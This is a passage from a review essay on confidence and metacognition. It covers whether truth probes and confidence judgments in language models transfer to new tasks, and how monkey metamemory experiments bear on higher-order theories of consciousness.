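| Test dataset | AUROC using all activations | AUROC using five directions |
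|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FEVER | 0.69 | 0.79 |

A researcher who tried only the ordinary probe would have found no transfer on two of the datasets. The size of the improvement is uncertain because another analysis in the same paper gives scores of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.72 for transfer from TruthfulQA in this model. This inconsistency indicates how much the results depend on the fitting procedure.

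Transfer results also depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". By the fourth of the model's 32 layers, the probe was nearly perfect on ordinary statements. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data transferred well.

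Azizian and colleagues took activations from the last layer and from three quarters of the way through the model, so the use of early layers can't explain why their probes failed to transfer. But they may have missed better layers near the middle, where Ying and colleagues' probes transferred best.

Choosing the right layer doesn't always make a probe transfer. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Both tasks used the same knowledge of geography. By contrast, a probe trained on simple sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of statement about where cities are. The extra counting steps interfered with transfer more than the change from arithmetic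 to geography did, although the longer lists also made the statements longer.

### Transfer below chance

A probe that detects nothing relevant in a new dataset should have an AUROC of about 0.5. The TruthfulQA probes scored below 0.5 on HaluEval, most of them far below, so they detected something systematic but ranked the answers in reverse order.

A shared signal could still be present in such a case. In the invented example, suppose that on a new task the number specific to A is 3 lower for right answers instead of 3 higher. The probe trained on A then has D = (1 − 9)/√10 = −2.53 and an AUROC of 0.04. The shared number is still higher for right answers, but the reversed number outweighs it in the probe's score.

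HaluEval probably contains a cue of this kind. Probes on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached an AUROC of 0.98 when trained and tested on HaluEval, but only 0.58 when trained and tested on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA. HaluEval's wrong answers probably differed from the right ones in style or some other easily detected way, which is a more likely explanation than GPT-2 having much more knowledge of HaluEval's subject matter. The corresponding difference in TruthfulQA probably ran in the opposite direction.

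Garg found direct evidence that wording can produce this effect by training classifiers on short word sequences from several sets of true and false statements that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had used to test truth probes in 2023. A classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another got every answer wrong when tested on statements that one number is smaller. The published probes were right 7 percent of the time for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one. Reversed wording could account for most of the smaller model's failure.

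The same comparison also provides some of the best evidence for a shared truth direction. Garg trained a word-based classifier on both kinds of number comparison and tested it on translations from Spanish to English, where it was 49 percent accurate, about the same as guessing. The published probes, trained and tested on the same datasets as the classifier, were 97 percent accurate for both models. Wording is therefore very unlikely to explain the probes' transfer from number comparisons to translations.

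### Removing directions and adding them

Concept erasure is another way to look for shared structure. A researcher removes the part of the activations that predicts a label, then tests what probes can still do. Ying and colleagues began by using it to find domain-general and domain-specific directions. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. They then did the same within each domain. Most of the directions from this second stage worked well in their own domain but were close to chance in others.

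This is good evidence that specific directions exist. The evidence for general ones has the same weakness as the joint probe, since the researchers again trained and tested them on the same domains. Different directions also don't necessarily represent separate signals. In *The Confidence Manifold*, one erasure method reduced AUROC on TruthfulQA to about 0.5 by removing a single direction. A second method removed 32 directions in sequence and left AUROC between 0.58 and 0.75.

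A second experiment gives better evidence of sharing. Ying and colleagues erased whatever linearly predicted one type of truth, retrained probes on the others, and tested how well they transferred. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, as the method guarantees. But some probes also stopped transferring to certain unerased types, while still working on others. If removing information about one type of truth damages transfer between two other types, all three probably shared some of that information.

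If transfer persists after erasure, however, the erasure may have left the shared signal in place. In the invented example, all three tasks have the same shared signal, but erasing the direction that separates right from wrong answers on task C removes mostly the number specific to C. Transfer from A to B therefore falls only from 0.59 to 0.58.

Steering tests whether a direction affects what a model does. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,024 questions from SimpleQA, a dataset they had not used to find the directions. They measured how much this changed the difference between the log-probability of the correct answer and that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about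 5 percent. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, reducing those odds by about 7 percent.

The effects are small, and the comparison favoured the specific directions because many of them came from factual statements similar to those SimpleQA covers. The general direction also reflected sycophantic lying, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Still, the result is consistent with the general direction being only a sum of specific ones that helps an experimenter read the activations but that the model doesn't use.

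### True statements and right answers

Azizian and colleagues studied whether a model's own answers were right, while most of Ying and colleagues' evidence concerns whether statements given to the model are true. Both could be correct, because a model might represent the truth of simple statements similarly across domains yet have no common signal of its own errors. When a model answers wrongly, it may well represent its answer as true.

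*The Confidence Manifold* measured how much this difference can matter. Its probes usually read activations while Qwen2-7B processed answers supplied by the researchers. On CommonsenseQA, one such probe had an AUROC of 0.96, but its directions had an AUROC of 0.69 when applied to answers the model had chosen itself. Even with the same model and subject matter, this drop was larger than many of those between different kinds of reasoning task.

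A direct test of a shared confidence signal would use the model's own answers throughout. Researchers could train a joint probe on answers from many domains, leave out one domain such as mathematics, and see whether the probe's score on that domain rises as they add other domains to the training data. They would also need to compare the probe with a text-only classifier trained on the same questions and answers.

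## Whether language models themselves carry confidence use to new tasks

When a probe works on a new subject, the experimenter is reading the model's confidence, whereas Kornell and colleagues' monkeys placed their own bets. In the equivalent test for a language model, the model's own ratings or refusals must separate right answers from wrong ones on subjects outside its training. Researchers don't need the model's activations for this, so they can also test closed models that outsiders are allowed to fine-tune (train further on chosen examples).

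In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on questions from MMLU-Pro (academic questions, most with ten options), GSM8K and TriviaQA. They then tested the models on new questions from the same three datasets and on TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning), which were not used in training.

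The models learned two kinds of confidence judgment. In the rating task, a model answered a question and gave a confidence rating between 0 and 1. In the comparison task, it received two questions, predicted which one it was more likely to answer correctly, and then answered both.

### Training a model on its own consistency

To find out how confident a model should be, the researchers asked it each training question ten times, with some randomness in how it chose its words. Its consistency on a question was the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one. Models often give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so consistency alone would make them overconfident. For example, MMLU-Pro questions on which eight of ten answers agree might have an accuracy of only 35 percent. The researchers therefore set the target rating as

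target = a(s) + ε

where s is the consistency on that question, a(s) is the model's accuracy on all questions with that consistency, and ε is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. The random part discouraged the model from repeating a few fixed values. In the comparison task, the target was simply the question with the higher consistency.

The target answer was always the model's most common answer, even when that answer was wrong. Training therefore taught the models very little about the subjects. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy hardly changed, so higher accuracy cannot explain its gains in AUROC.

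When the researchers used raw consistency as the target instead, AUROC was about the same, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.27 larger. Consistency was thus enough to train the model to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct, while the accuracy data brought its confidence ratings closer to its actual accuracy.

### Smaller gains on new subjects

Before training, GPT-4.1-mini's confidence ratings clustered around values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Their AUROC on GSM8K was 0.53, close to chance, and rose to 0.76 after training. Across the three training subjects, AUROC on new questions rose by 0.17 (95 percent interval 0.14 to 0.20). On the three outside sets, it rose by 0.05 (0.02 to 0.07). The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on the outside sets after different kinds of training.

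| Test set | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The difference between the gains of 0.17 and 0.05 probably exaggerates how much the change of subject matters. After training on all three subjects together, the ratings' average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.77 on those subjects and from 0.65 to 0.70 on the outside sets. The ratings had more room to improve on the training subjects because they started lower there. The averages are also hard to compare because the sets differ in format and difficulty. Training a model to rate its answers to legal questions would show how high its AUROC on LegalBench could go, and so how much of the possible gain had transferred.

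Calibration transferred less well. On GSM8K, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.04. On the outside sets it fell by only 0.03 overall, and on TruthfulQA it grew from 0.10 to 0.18. One possible reason is that the researchers had removed many of the questions the model always answered the same way, which lowered its accuracy on the training sets. GPT-4.1-mini may have learned to give low ratings in general and carried over that habit as well as some sensitivity. Low ratings would fit TruthfulQA poorly, because each question has two options and even guessing is right half the time.

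The model applied a trained response to new first-order tasks, which is behavioural transfer in the sense of the monkey experiments. The effect is modest and could come from a public cue. GPT-4.1-mini may have learned which kinds of question it tends to answer inconsistently, such as those about obscure people, and a text-only classifier could learn the same thing. Comparing the model with such a classifier on the outside sets would show whether the model used anything beyond that cue.

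### From rating answers to comparing them

Training on one kind of confidence judgment did not reliably improve the other. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on comparisons, its ratings had a slightly lower AUROC on the outside sets (change −0.02, interval −0.04 to 0.01). After training on ratings, the model was no better at picking the question it would answer correctly (change 0.00, interval −0.02 to 0.03) and slightly worse at picking the question with the higher consistency. Transfer was similarly limited in Llama.

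Steyvers and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1-mini learned rating and comparing as separate routines, not as two expressions of one uncertainty signal. The results support separate routines, but both could still draw on the same signal. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to turn an existing signal into a number, which would not help it choose between two questions. The macaque Murph had a similar problem. He selectively declined hard trials but bet high on almost everything.

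The main tests of transfer between judgments also used only the outside sets, so they changed the subject and the judgment at the same time. Even direct training on ratings had raised AUROC on those sets by just 0.05, which left little improvement to transfer. The interval for ratings is narrow enough that training on comparisons is unlikely to have raised their AUROC by even half that much. The evidence against transfer from ratings to comparisons is weaker. Training on comparisons improved the model's choice of the question it would answer correctly by 0.05, and training on ratings could have produced more than half of that improvement without the test detecting it.

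Compared with training on ratings alone, joint training on both judgments raised the AUROC of both models' ratings on the outside sets by a further 0.03 and reduced their calibration error by 0.03 to 0.04. GPT-4.1-mini also became better at picking the question with the higher consistency, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.67 after training on comparisons alone, but Llama's score fell from 0.69 to 0.66.

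Steyvers and colleagues suggest that joint training encourages a partly shared representation of uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that the joint model saw more examples. Training another model on the same total number of examples, all of them ratings, would separate the effects of variety and quantity. Joint training also can't show that a shared signal would serve a third kind of judgment, just as a joint probe can't show that its training domains share a signal. The researchers propose testing abstention and error detection next. Testing abstention in a model trained on ratings and comparisons, but never on abstention, would check whether the signal extends to a new kind of judgment.

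Training on a variety of subjects also seems to matter. GPT-4.1-mini improved little on other subjects, and sometimes got worse, after training on comparisons in only one. After training on all three, it improved on the outside sets. This resembles Brown's proposal that varied training taught the monkeys to rely on uncertainty. In both cases, however, more variety came with more practice, so the extra practice may explain the result.

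### Subjects where confidence is less informative

A model's confidence may be a better guide to its accuracy in some subjects than in others. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 5,000 questions from TriviaQA. Confidence was the average log-probability of the words in an answer, which is higher when the model assigns those words a higher probability.

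Because the M-ratio doesn't suit open questions, Cacioli used a score from information theory:

score = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right without knowing the confidence, and I(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. The skilled bettor from the first section would score 0.22.

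| Subject | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 0.256 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.079 |
| Geography | 0.284 | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.084 |
| History and politics | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.143 |
| Arts and literature | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.191 |
| Sports | 0.269 | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Popular culture | 0.331 | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.275 |

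Confidence was least informative about science and technology in all four models. In the Llama model that was further trained to follow instructions, confidence was less informative than in the base Llama model on science (0.140 compared with 0.256) but more informative on sports (0.350 compared with 0.269). This suggests that such training can change the subjects on which confidence is useful, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

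An earlier version of the study also reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that finding after discovering that the automatic scorer often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, which penalised wordy models. The result for science held after the correction. The corrected scorer still makes some errors. When people checked a sample of the answers it had rejected, they judged 18 percent to be right. If correct science answers are harder to recognise automatically, the science scores may still be too low.

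These differences don't imply a separate signal for each subject. Cacioli used the same measure of confidence throughout, and it predicted accuracy better in some subjects than in others. The questions may also have differed in difficulty, which the score doesn't fully correct for. But the differences affect the results of a transfer test. A model that learned from popular culture questions to decline answers with a low probability could apply the same rule correctly to science and still benefit less from it.

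### Does confidence affect whether a model declines?

Cacioli's results show that the models' answer probabilities were informative, but not that the models used them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models use such probabilities, with 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA rewritten with four options. GPT-4o first had to choose an answer. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave that answer, calibrated against its accuracy on separate questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining.

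GPT-4o declined 57 percent of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which ones it declined far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia articles matched it. In a statistical model that included all these factors, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 77 percent.

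Declining to answer helped GPT-4o less than it could have. Its accuracy was 64 percent when it had to answer every question and 69 percent on the questions it chose to answer. The study reports an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence. In the simple signal detection model, answering only the 43 percent of questions with the highest confidence would bring accuracy to about 94 percent, or about 86 percent if the AUROC were only 0.80. Confidence was the best predictor of declining, but GPT-4o still declined many questions it was likely to get right and answered many it was likely to get wrong.

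To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They computed the difference between its average activations on 25 trials where it strongly preferred an answer to declining and 25 where it preferred an answer only slightly. They then added this difference to Gemma's activations or subtracted it on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28 percent of these questions without steering, 66.5 percent with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence.

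Steering clearly changed how often Gemma declined, but it may not have done so by changing Gemma's confidence. The researchers had defined the direction partly by how close Gemma was to declining, so it could represent a tendency to choose the fifth option (declining). They estimate that 67 percent of the effect came from a shift in probability from declining to the real answers. However, Gemma declined exactly when the fifth option had the highest probability, so this shift is nearly the same thing as the effect. Gemma's answer probabilities also predicted its accuracy poorly (AUROC 0.62).

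Response competition was possible because the test listed the option to decline next to the answers. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, so this fifth option could have meant "none of these" instead of "I don't know".

In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to decline to answer whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o declined more often when the threshold was higher or its confidence was lower, and the two effects were similar in size. But it was too cautious, since at 80 percent confidence it declined half the time when the threshold was only about 46 percent.

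The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Monkeys need thousands of trials to learn a decline response, whereas a language model can start using one after a one-sentence instruction but may not follow the same instruction when it is reworded. Because every phase used the same questions, the experiment doesn't test transfer to a new task.

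### A visual task and a memory task

*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of its five authors with the earlier steering experiment, gave models both a perceptual task and a memory task. In the perceptual task, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts images had to choose which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast. In the memory task, it had to choose which of two cities had the larger population. The study measured confidence as the difference between the scores the model gave to the two possible answers.

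In both tasks, this difference was larger for right answers than for wrong ones, even among questions of similar difficulty. It also showed a pattern called the folded X, in which confidence in right answers rises as the questions get easier while confidence in wrong answers falls. Signal detection theory predicts this. On an easy question, the internal reading usually lies far on the correct side of the boundary. An error happens only when noise pushes the reading across the boundary, and the reading then usually lands just past it, where confidence is low.

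The researchers let the model withhold its answers only in the contrast task. They showed it the picture and its own answer again and told it to withhold the answer unless that answer had at least a 60 percent chance of being right. The internal score difference predicted which answers the model withheld with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for stimulus strength (the actual difference in contrast). Using both gave 0.843, so stimulus strength added almost nothing to the score difference.

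The model's decisions to withhold answers therefore depended on more than how small the difference in contrast was. But this doesn't show that it used a private cue, because pictures with the same difference in contrast had different random patterns. The picture was available to the model when it made its choice, and an observer could see the same patterns.

The model also applied the wrong threshold, hardly following the instruction about when to release its answers. It withheld 88 percent of them, although 91 percent of those it withheld were right. Of the answers it released, 99.95 percent were right, so it ranked its answers well.

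The study therefore does not quite show the transfer from perception to memory that the monkeys showed. The folded X appeared in both tasks, but two separate sources of noisy evidence would each produce it. A behavioural test would train the model to withhold answers about contrast at the right threshold, then let it withhold answers about cities without further training. Accuracy was 92 percent for contrast and 62 percent for cities, so researchers would first have to make the tasks equally difficult.

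### Knowing an answer is right or standing by it

A model's confidence ratings may predict which answers it will withhold without being a good guide to accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence in words or numbers. A later prompt showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Animal experiments usually have to infer confidence from the choice to decline alone. Because the models also gave separate ratings, Kumaran could compare those ratings with both the later choice and the accuracy of the answer.

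The ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted accuracy, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The models' answer probabilities, where available, predicted the two about equally well.

Ratings could predict a model's choices better than its accuracy even if they were purely estimates of accuracy. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60 percent, the ratings will predict its choices perfectly, however poor the estimates are. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the answer probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not accuracy (0.49). Kumaran concludes that ratings reflect a model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right.

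Mistaken estimates of accuracy could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model overestimates its knowledge of a painter. The mistake will raise its rating and make it more likely to release the answer, but it won't make the answer right. The part of the rating that comes from such mistakes will predict the choice without predicting accuracy, even though the model based both on an estimate of accuracy. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate can still count as confidence, so part of the disagreement is about what to call the signal.

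Activations from Gemma 4 31B suggest that a state related to withholding answers forms early. Kumaran trained probes on activations recorded just after the model answered, before any mention of withholding the answer. The probes predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Steering along a direction linked to the confidence ratings, after removing its overlap with the answer probabilities, also changed how often Gemma withheld answers. Some state linked to the ratings therefore influences the choice, but that state could be a readiness to commit to an answer or a faulty estimate of accuracy.

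A transfer test that only compared a model's confidence ratings with its refusals could be misleading, because the two might agree on a new task even if both were poor predictors of which answers were right. Researchers therefore need to score both the ratings and the refusals against accuracy.

### What a strict test would require

A survey by Liu and colleagues describes experiments by Christopher Ackerman that borrow from animal research. Models play a game in which they must act on what they know instead of reporting their confidence, and in some settings they can. Avoiding self-reports makes it harder for a model to succeed by repeating how people talk about confidence. But the survey also cites the objection that apparent metacognition in language models is a by-product of patterns copied from their training data.

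This objection is particularly serious for transfer tests. Brown's monkeys had little or no experience of declining memory tests before the transfer session. A language model's training text includes people admitting ignorance on practically every subject and plenty of evidence about which topics most people find hard, and its developers may have trained it to refuse questions. The model could therefore decline sensibly in a "new" domain without transferring anything from the experiment or using a private signal.

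A strict version of the test would start by removing words about confidence from the task. After answering each geography question, the model would produce one of two meaningless symbols, which would carry the same stakes as the two icons in Kornell and colleagues' betting experiment. The model would have to learn from the rewards alone to switch from one symbol to the other when its chance of being right crossed two-thirds. Researchers could swap the symbols' stakes for half of the models in case the models already associated one symbol with doubt.

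The transfer task should be one that the model can already do with about the same accuracy but has never used the symbols for. Researchers would then freeze the model's weights and ask each question in a separate conversation without feedback. This would prevent the model from learning during the test, which is very difficult to guarantee with a monkey.

To tell private cues from public ones, researchers could randomly split a set of invented facts, such as the birthplaces of fictional people, into two halves and teach each half to a different copy of a model. They would do this before training the copies to bet, so that learning the facts could not disrupt the betting, and would leave these facts out of the betting training. Both copies would then answer the same questions about all the people. Because the split would be random, the wording of the questions would not indicate which facts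 a copy had studied.

Suppose each copy correctly answers 90 percent of the questions about facts it studied and 10 percent of the others. If it places large bets on exactly the questions about facts it studied, its bets have an AUROC of 0.90. If it relies only on how obscure a question sounds, its expected AUROC is about 0.5. Researchers could also vary how often each fact appeared in training to produce memories of different strengths, much as Brown did by varying delays. Unlike with a delay, an observer could not work out the number of repetitions from the test.

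A model that writes out its reasoning produces public cues of its own, such as the length of the reasoning and phrases like "I'm not certain". Researchers could exclude these cues by having the model bet before it answers, with no written reasoning. A second group of models could bet after answering, to show how much the cues help.

Two control groups would help to interpret a success. The first would receive the same number of rewards for each symbol, but regardless of accuracy, which would reveal any habit of favouring one symbol. The second would learn to bet on geography questions, with rewards based on another model's accuracy. If the second group did equally well on the new task, general knowledge of which questions are hard might be enough to explain the success. Each condition would also need several separately trained models, because thousands of questions give a precise score for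 one model but still test only one training run.

A model that passed might have linked one of the symbols to the concept of uncertainty, which it had learned from human writing. That could explain why it used the symbol in a new domain, but not how it distinguished the invented facts it had studied from those it hadn't. To find out whether a model can learn the rule without such writing, researchers would have to train one from scratch on text with expressions of uncertainty removed, which is probably practical only for a small model.

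## What transfer would show about higher-order states and consciousness

A monkey or a language model that passed a strict transfer test would have access to a signal that tracks its chance of being right in more than one task. It would still be unclear whether that signal represents the subject's own mental state, and whether it is evidence of consciousness.

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the system that has it also represents itself as being in it. Seeing a red apple involves a first-order representation, which is about the world, and believing that one is seeing a red apple is a higher-order representation, because it is about another representation. The main argument for these theories is that anyone in a conscious state is aware of being in it, and to be aware of something is to represent it, so every conscious state must come with a representation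 of that state. The argument works only if "aware" means the same thing in both steps, which a critic can deny.

*How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) compares three theories that differ over what the higher-order representation contains. In higher-order state space theory, it contains only the strength of a first-order representation. In perceptual reality monitoring theory, it also indicates whether the first-order representation comes from the outside world or from imagination and noise. In a third theory, it also includes the first-order representation's content, such as the redness of an apple. A domain-general confidence signal fits higher-order state space theory best, because it carries strength without content. However well it transferred, it could not by itself be the representation the third theory requires, since it would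 be the same for a faint line and a half-forgotten name.

### Confidence about the mind or about the world

A system can have accurate confidence without representing any of its own states. Confidence is a natural candidate for a higher-order representation because it seems to concern how reliable a perception or memory is, but in the signal detection model, the same internal reading supplies both the answer and the confidence. To set its confidence, an ideal observer needs only an estimate about the stimulus, such as an 80 percent chance that the left line is longer.

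The thought that the left line is longer is first-order, while the thought that I am uncertain whether it is longer is higher-order. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) insist on this distinction and argue that a metacognitive process must be about another mental process, not merely control it. Attention controls perception, for example, but is not considered metacognitive. By the same reasoning, a monkey's bet could depend on the strength of its memory without the monkey representing that memory.

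### Shea and Heyes's argument

In *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, Shea and Heyes (2009) make the most developed case for using transfer as evidence of consciousness. They first reject simple comparisons between animal and human behaviour. In experiments by Cowey and Stoerig, monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side could touch targets on their blind side almost perfectly. When they could instead press a box that meant "no target", they pressed it on 92 to 98 percent of the trials with a target on that side. This resembles human blindsight, in which people respond to things they report not seeing. But concluding that the damage removed conscious vision requires assuming that healthy monkeys have it. Shea and Heyes want to identify a mechanism that accompanies consciousness in people and then test whether animals have it too.

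In an experiment that Hampton published in 2001, a monkey saw one of four pictures, waited between 12.5 and 200 seconds, and then touched one flag to take a memory test or another to escape it. A right answer earned a peanut, and escaping earned a less attractive pellet. On about a third of the trials, the test was compulsory. Accuracy on compulsory tests fell as the delay grew, but accuracy on chosen tests remained high. If the monkey had decided only by the length of the delay, it would have done as badly on chosen tests after a long delay as on compulsory ones. Its choice therefore probably depended on the memory itself.

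From this result, the argument runs as follows.

1. The monkey has an internal state that tracks the strength of its memory, whichever picture it saw, and that guides its choice. This state represents the monkey's own memory, because the monkey makes a mistake if it takes the test after forgetting the picture.
2. Such a representation isn't enough for consciousness. A computer that keeps track of its own memory registers has one too.
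3. When people consciously recall something and use this to predict how they will do on a test, their sense of remembering responds to anything that weakens the memory. It can also guide many different actions.
4. If an animal's representation of its memory is equally flexible in both respects, this is good evidence that the animal consciously remembers.
5. Researchers can test for this flexibility by checking whether the animal's success transfers to a range of new tests of metamemory, the ability to judge one's own memory.

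Step 5 requires two kinds of transfer. In one, the researcher weakens the memory in a new way. A monkey that learned to escape after long delays would see some pictures only briefly, with the delay held constant. The researcher would reward these trials regardless of the answer, so the monkey couldn't learn during the test that brief pictures lead to failure. But it might have learned this earlier in life, so Shea and Heyes suggest also weakening memories directly with drugs or electrical stimulation. In the other, the monkey has to use its judgment for a new action, such as pulling a lever, or in a test that rewards it for choosing the picture it has not seen.

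Step 1 is open to a first-order reply. At the moment of choice, the monkey might try to recall what was on the screen and take the test if it succeeds. It would then be using a memory without representing it. Shea and Heyes themselves note that even after every transfer test, a sceptic could say that the memory merely drives the monkey's choices without the monkey understanding it as a memory.

Step 3 depends on introspection, as they acknowledge. They propose checking it in people by testing whether the two kinds of flexibility appear only when people report a conscious memory. The result matters because some researchers think metacognition and consciousness can occur without each other. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, treats this possibility as the main problem for inferring one from the other.

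Successful transfer could support global workspace theory, a rival to higher-order theories, just as well. If flexibility is what turns a representation of memory into evidence of consciousness, then flexibility alone might be enough. Shea and Heyes point out that this resembles the global workspace view, in which information is conscious when it is available to many specialised systems at once.

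### How the monkey experiments measure up

None of the monkey experiments in this literature clearly combines both kinds of transfer. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys moved from perception to memory, a larger change of task than Shea and Heyes ask for, but kept using the same two betting icons. Brown's monkeys also kept the same thumbs-down symbol. The monkeys in the task Templer describes come closer to the first kind, since they continued to decline appropriately when researchers strengthened or weakened their memories in new ways. Evidence on new actions is less encouraging. The macaque Murph declined hard trials selectively but bet high on nearly everything, although the stakes gave him little reason to bet low.

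Shea and Heyes also object that bets placed after an answer, like those of Kornell and colleagues' monkeys, may depend on a publicly observable cue, such as response time. Hampton's monkey had to choose whether to take the test before it appeared, so it had no answer to observe.

*Submetacognition*, a 2026 conference abstract, extends this objection to people. It proposes that agents rarely, perhaps never, need to represent their mental states to act flexibly, because access to their own behaviour is enough. Hampton's result is hard to explain on this view unless the monkey behaved differently during the delay when it remembered the picture. Basile and colleagues looked for one such behaviour, using posture to keep track of the answer, and found no evidence of it.

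Kornell, who led the betting experiment, concludes in *Metacognition in Humans and Animals* that animals can apply metacognitive judgments in new contexts, but that the abilities they have shown so far are consistent with consciousness and do not require it. This is a reasonable summary of the behavioural evidence. One can describe every step of the betting task without mentioning experience, so any inference to consciousness has to rest on a theory or on what accompanies consciousness in people.

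### Declining as a judgment of risk

Carruthers and Williams think the monkey experiments do not show metacognition. On their account, a monkey facing a difficult display imagines the likely result of each response, a dull timeout if it answers and a quick move to the next trial if it declines, and prefers whichever feels better. The monkey is making a decision about risk in the world, but unlike the learned-cue explanations, this account credits it with flexible, deliberate choice.

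People who do the same tasks often say they declined because they knew they were unsure. Carruthers and Williams consider this weak evidence, since people readily interpret their own behaviour in mental terms after the fact. Someone may decline because they are uncertain, even if their awareness of being uncertain plays no part in the choice.

Their main evidence is a 2019 experiment by Nicholson, Williams and others, in which autistic and non-autistic adults did two tasks. In one, modelled on tasks used with monkeys, participants could decline to answer. In the other, they reported their confidence in words. Scores on the two tasks should correlate if both rely on the same metacognitive ability, but the correlation was close to zero in both groups. Autistic participants did as well as the others at declining but worse at reporting confidence, and only performance at reporting confidence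 was related to skill at working out what other people think.

A near-zero correlation is not very informative by itself, because noisy scores can hide a real relationship. The difference between the groups is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that stating confidence draws on the ability to understand minds, whereas declining doesn't. But the difference could also mean that people have two forms of metacognition, only one of which needs that ability. Carruthers and Williams concede this possibility but see little reason to believe it.

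Transfer does little to distinguish the risk account from the metacognitive one. A monkey that can foresee failure in one task can presumably foresee it in another, so the risk account also predicts that it will decline hard trials on a new task. To separate the two accounts, a researcher would need a case in which the animal's estimate of its own memory and its expectation of reward would lead it to different choices.

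If Carruthers is right, the consequences for consciousness depend on which theory one holds. In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, Carruthers says that higher-order thought theories make it unlikely that many other animals have conscious experiences. A critic could argue that this counts against the theories, because it is more obvious that monkeys are conscious than that the theories are true.

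### Monitoring without concepts of mind

*From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) falls between these positions. Proust argues that an animal can monitor and control its own cognitive activity without any concept of memory, knowledge or belief. In this "procedural" metacognition, cues such as how quickly an answer comes to mind produce a feeling of certainty or uncertainty, which then guides the decision. Over time, the animal learns which cues predict success.

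Young children provide some of the best evidence for this, because their monitoring apparently develops before they can report on it. In one experiment, infants of 12 and 18 months pointed to the box where they thought an adult had hidden a toy, then searched inside it. The toy was out of reach, so the researchers could measure how long the infants kept trying. Their persistence depended both on whether they had chosen correctly and on how long they had needed to remember the location. In another experiment, children aged about three and a half gave explicit confidence ratings that were no higher for pictures they remembered than for pictures they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the faces that stood for high confidence when they had remembered correctly.

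Carruthers objects that such a broad definition makes metacognition trivial, because the systems that control movement also predict and correct their own errors. Proust replies that automatic systems act directly on their predictions, whereas metacognition produces conscious feelings that an agent can follow or ignore. This answers the objection but makes it harder to infer consciousness from metacognition, because researchers would have to establish that an animal has conscious feelings before calling its behaviour metacognitive.

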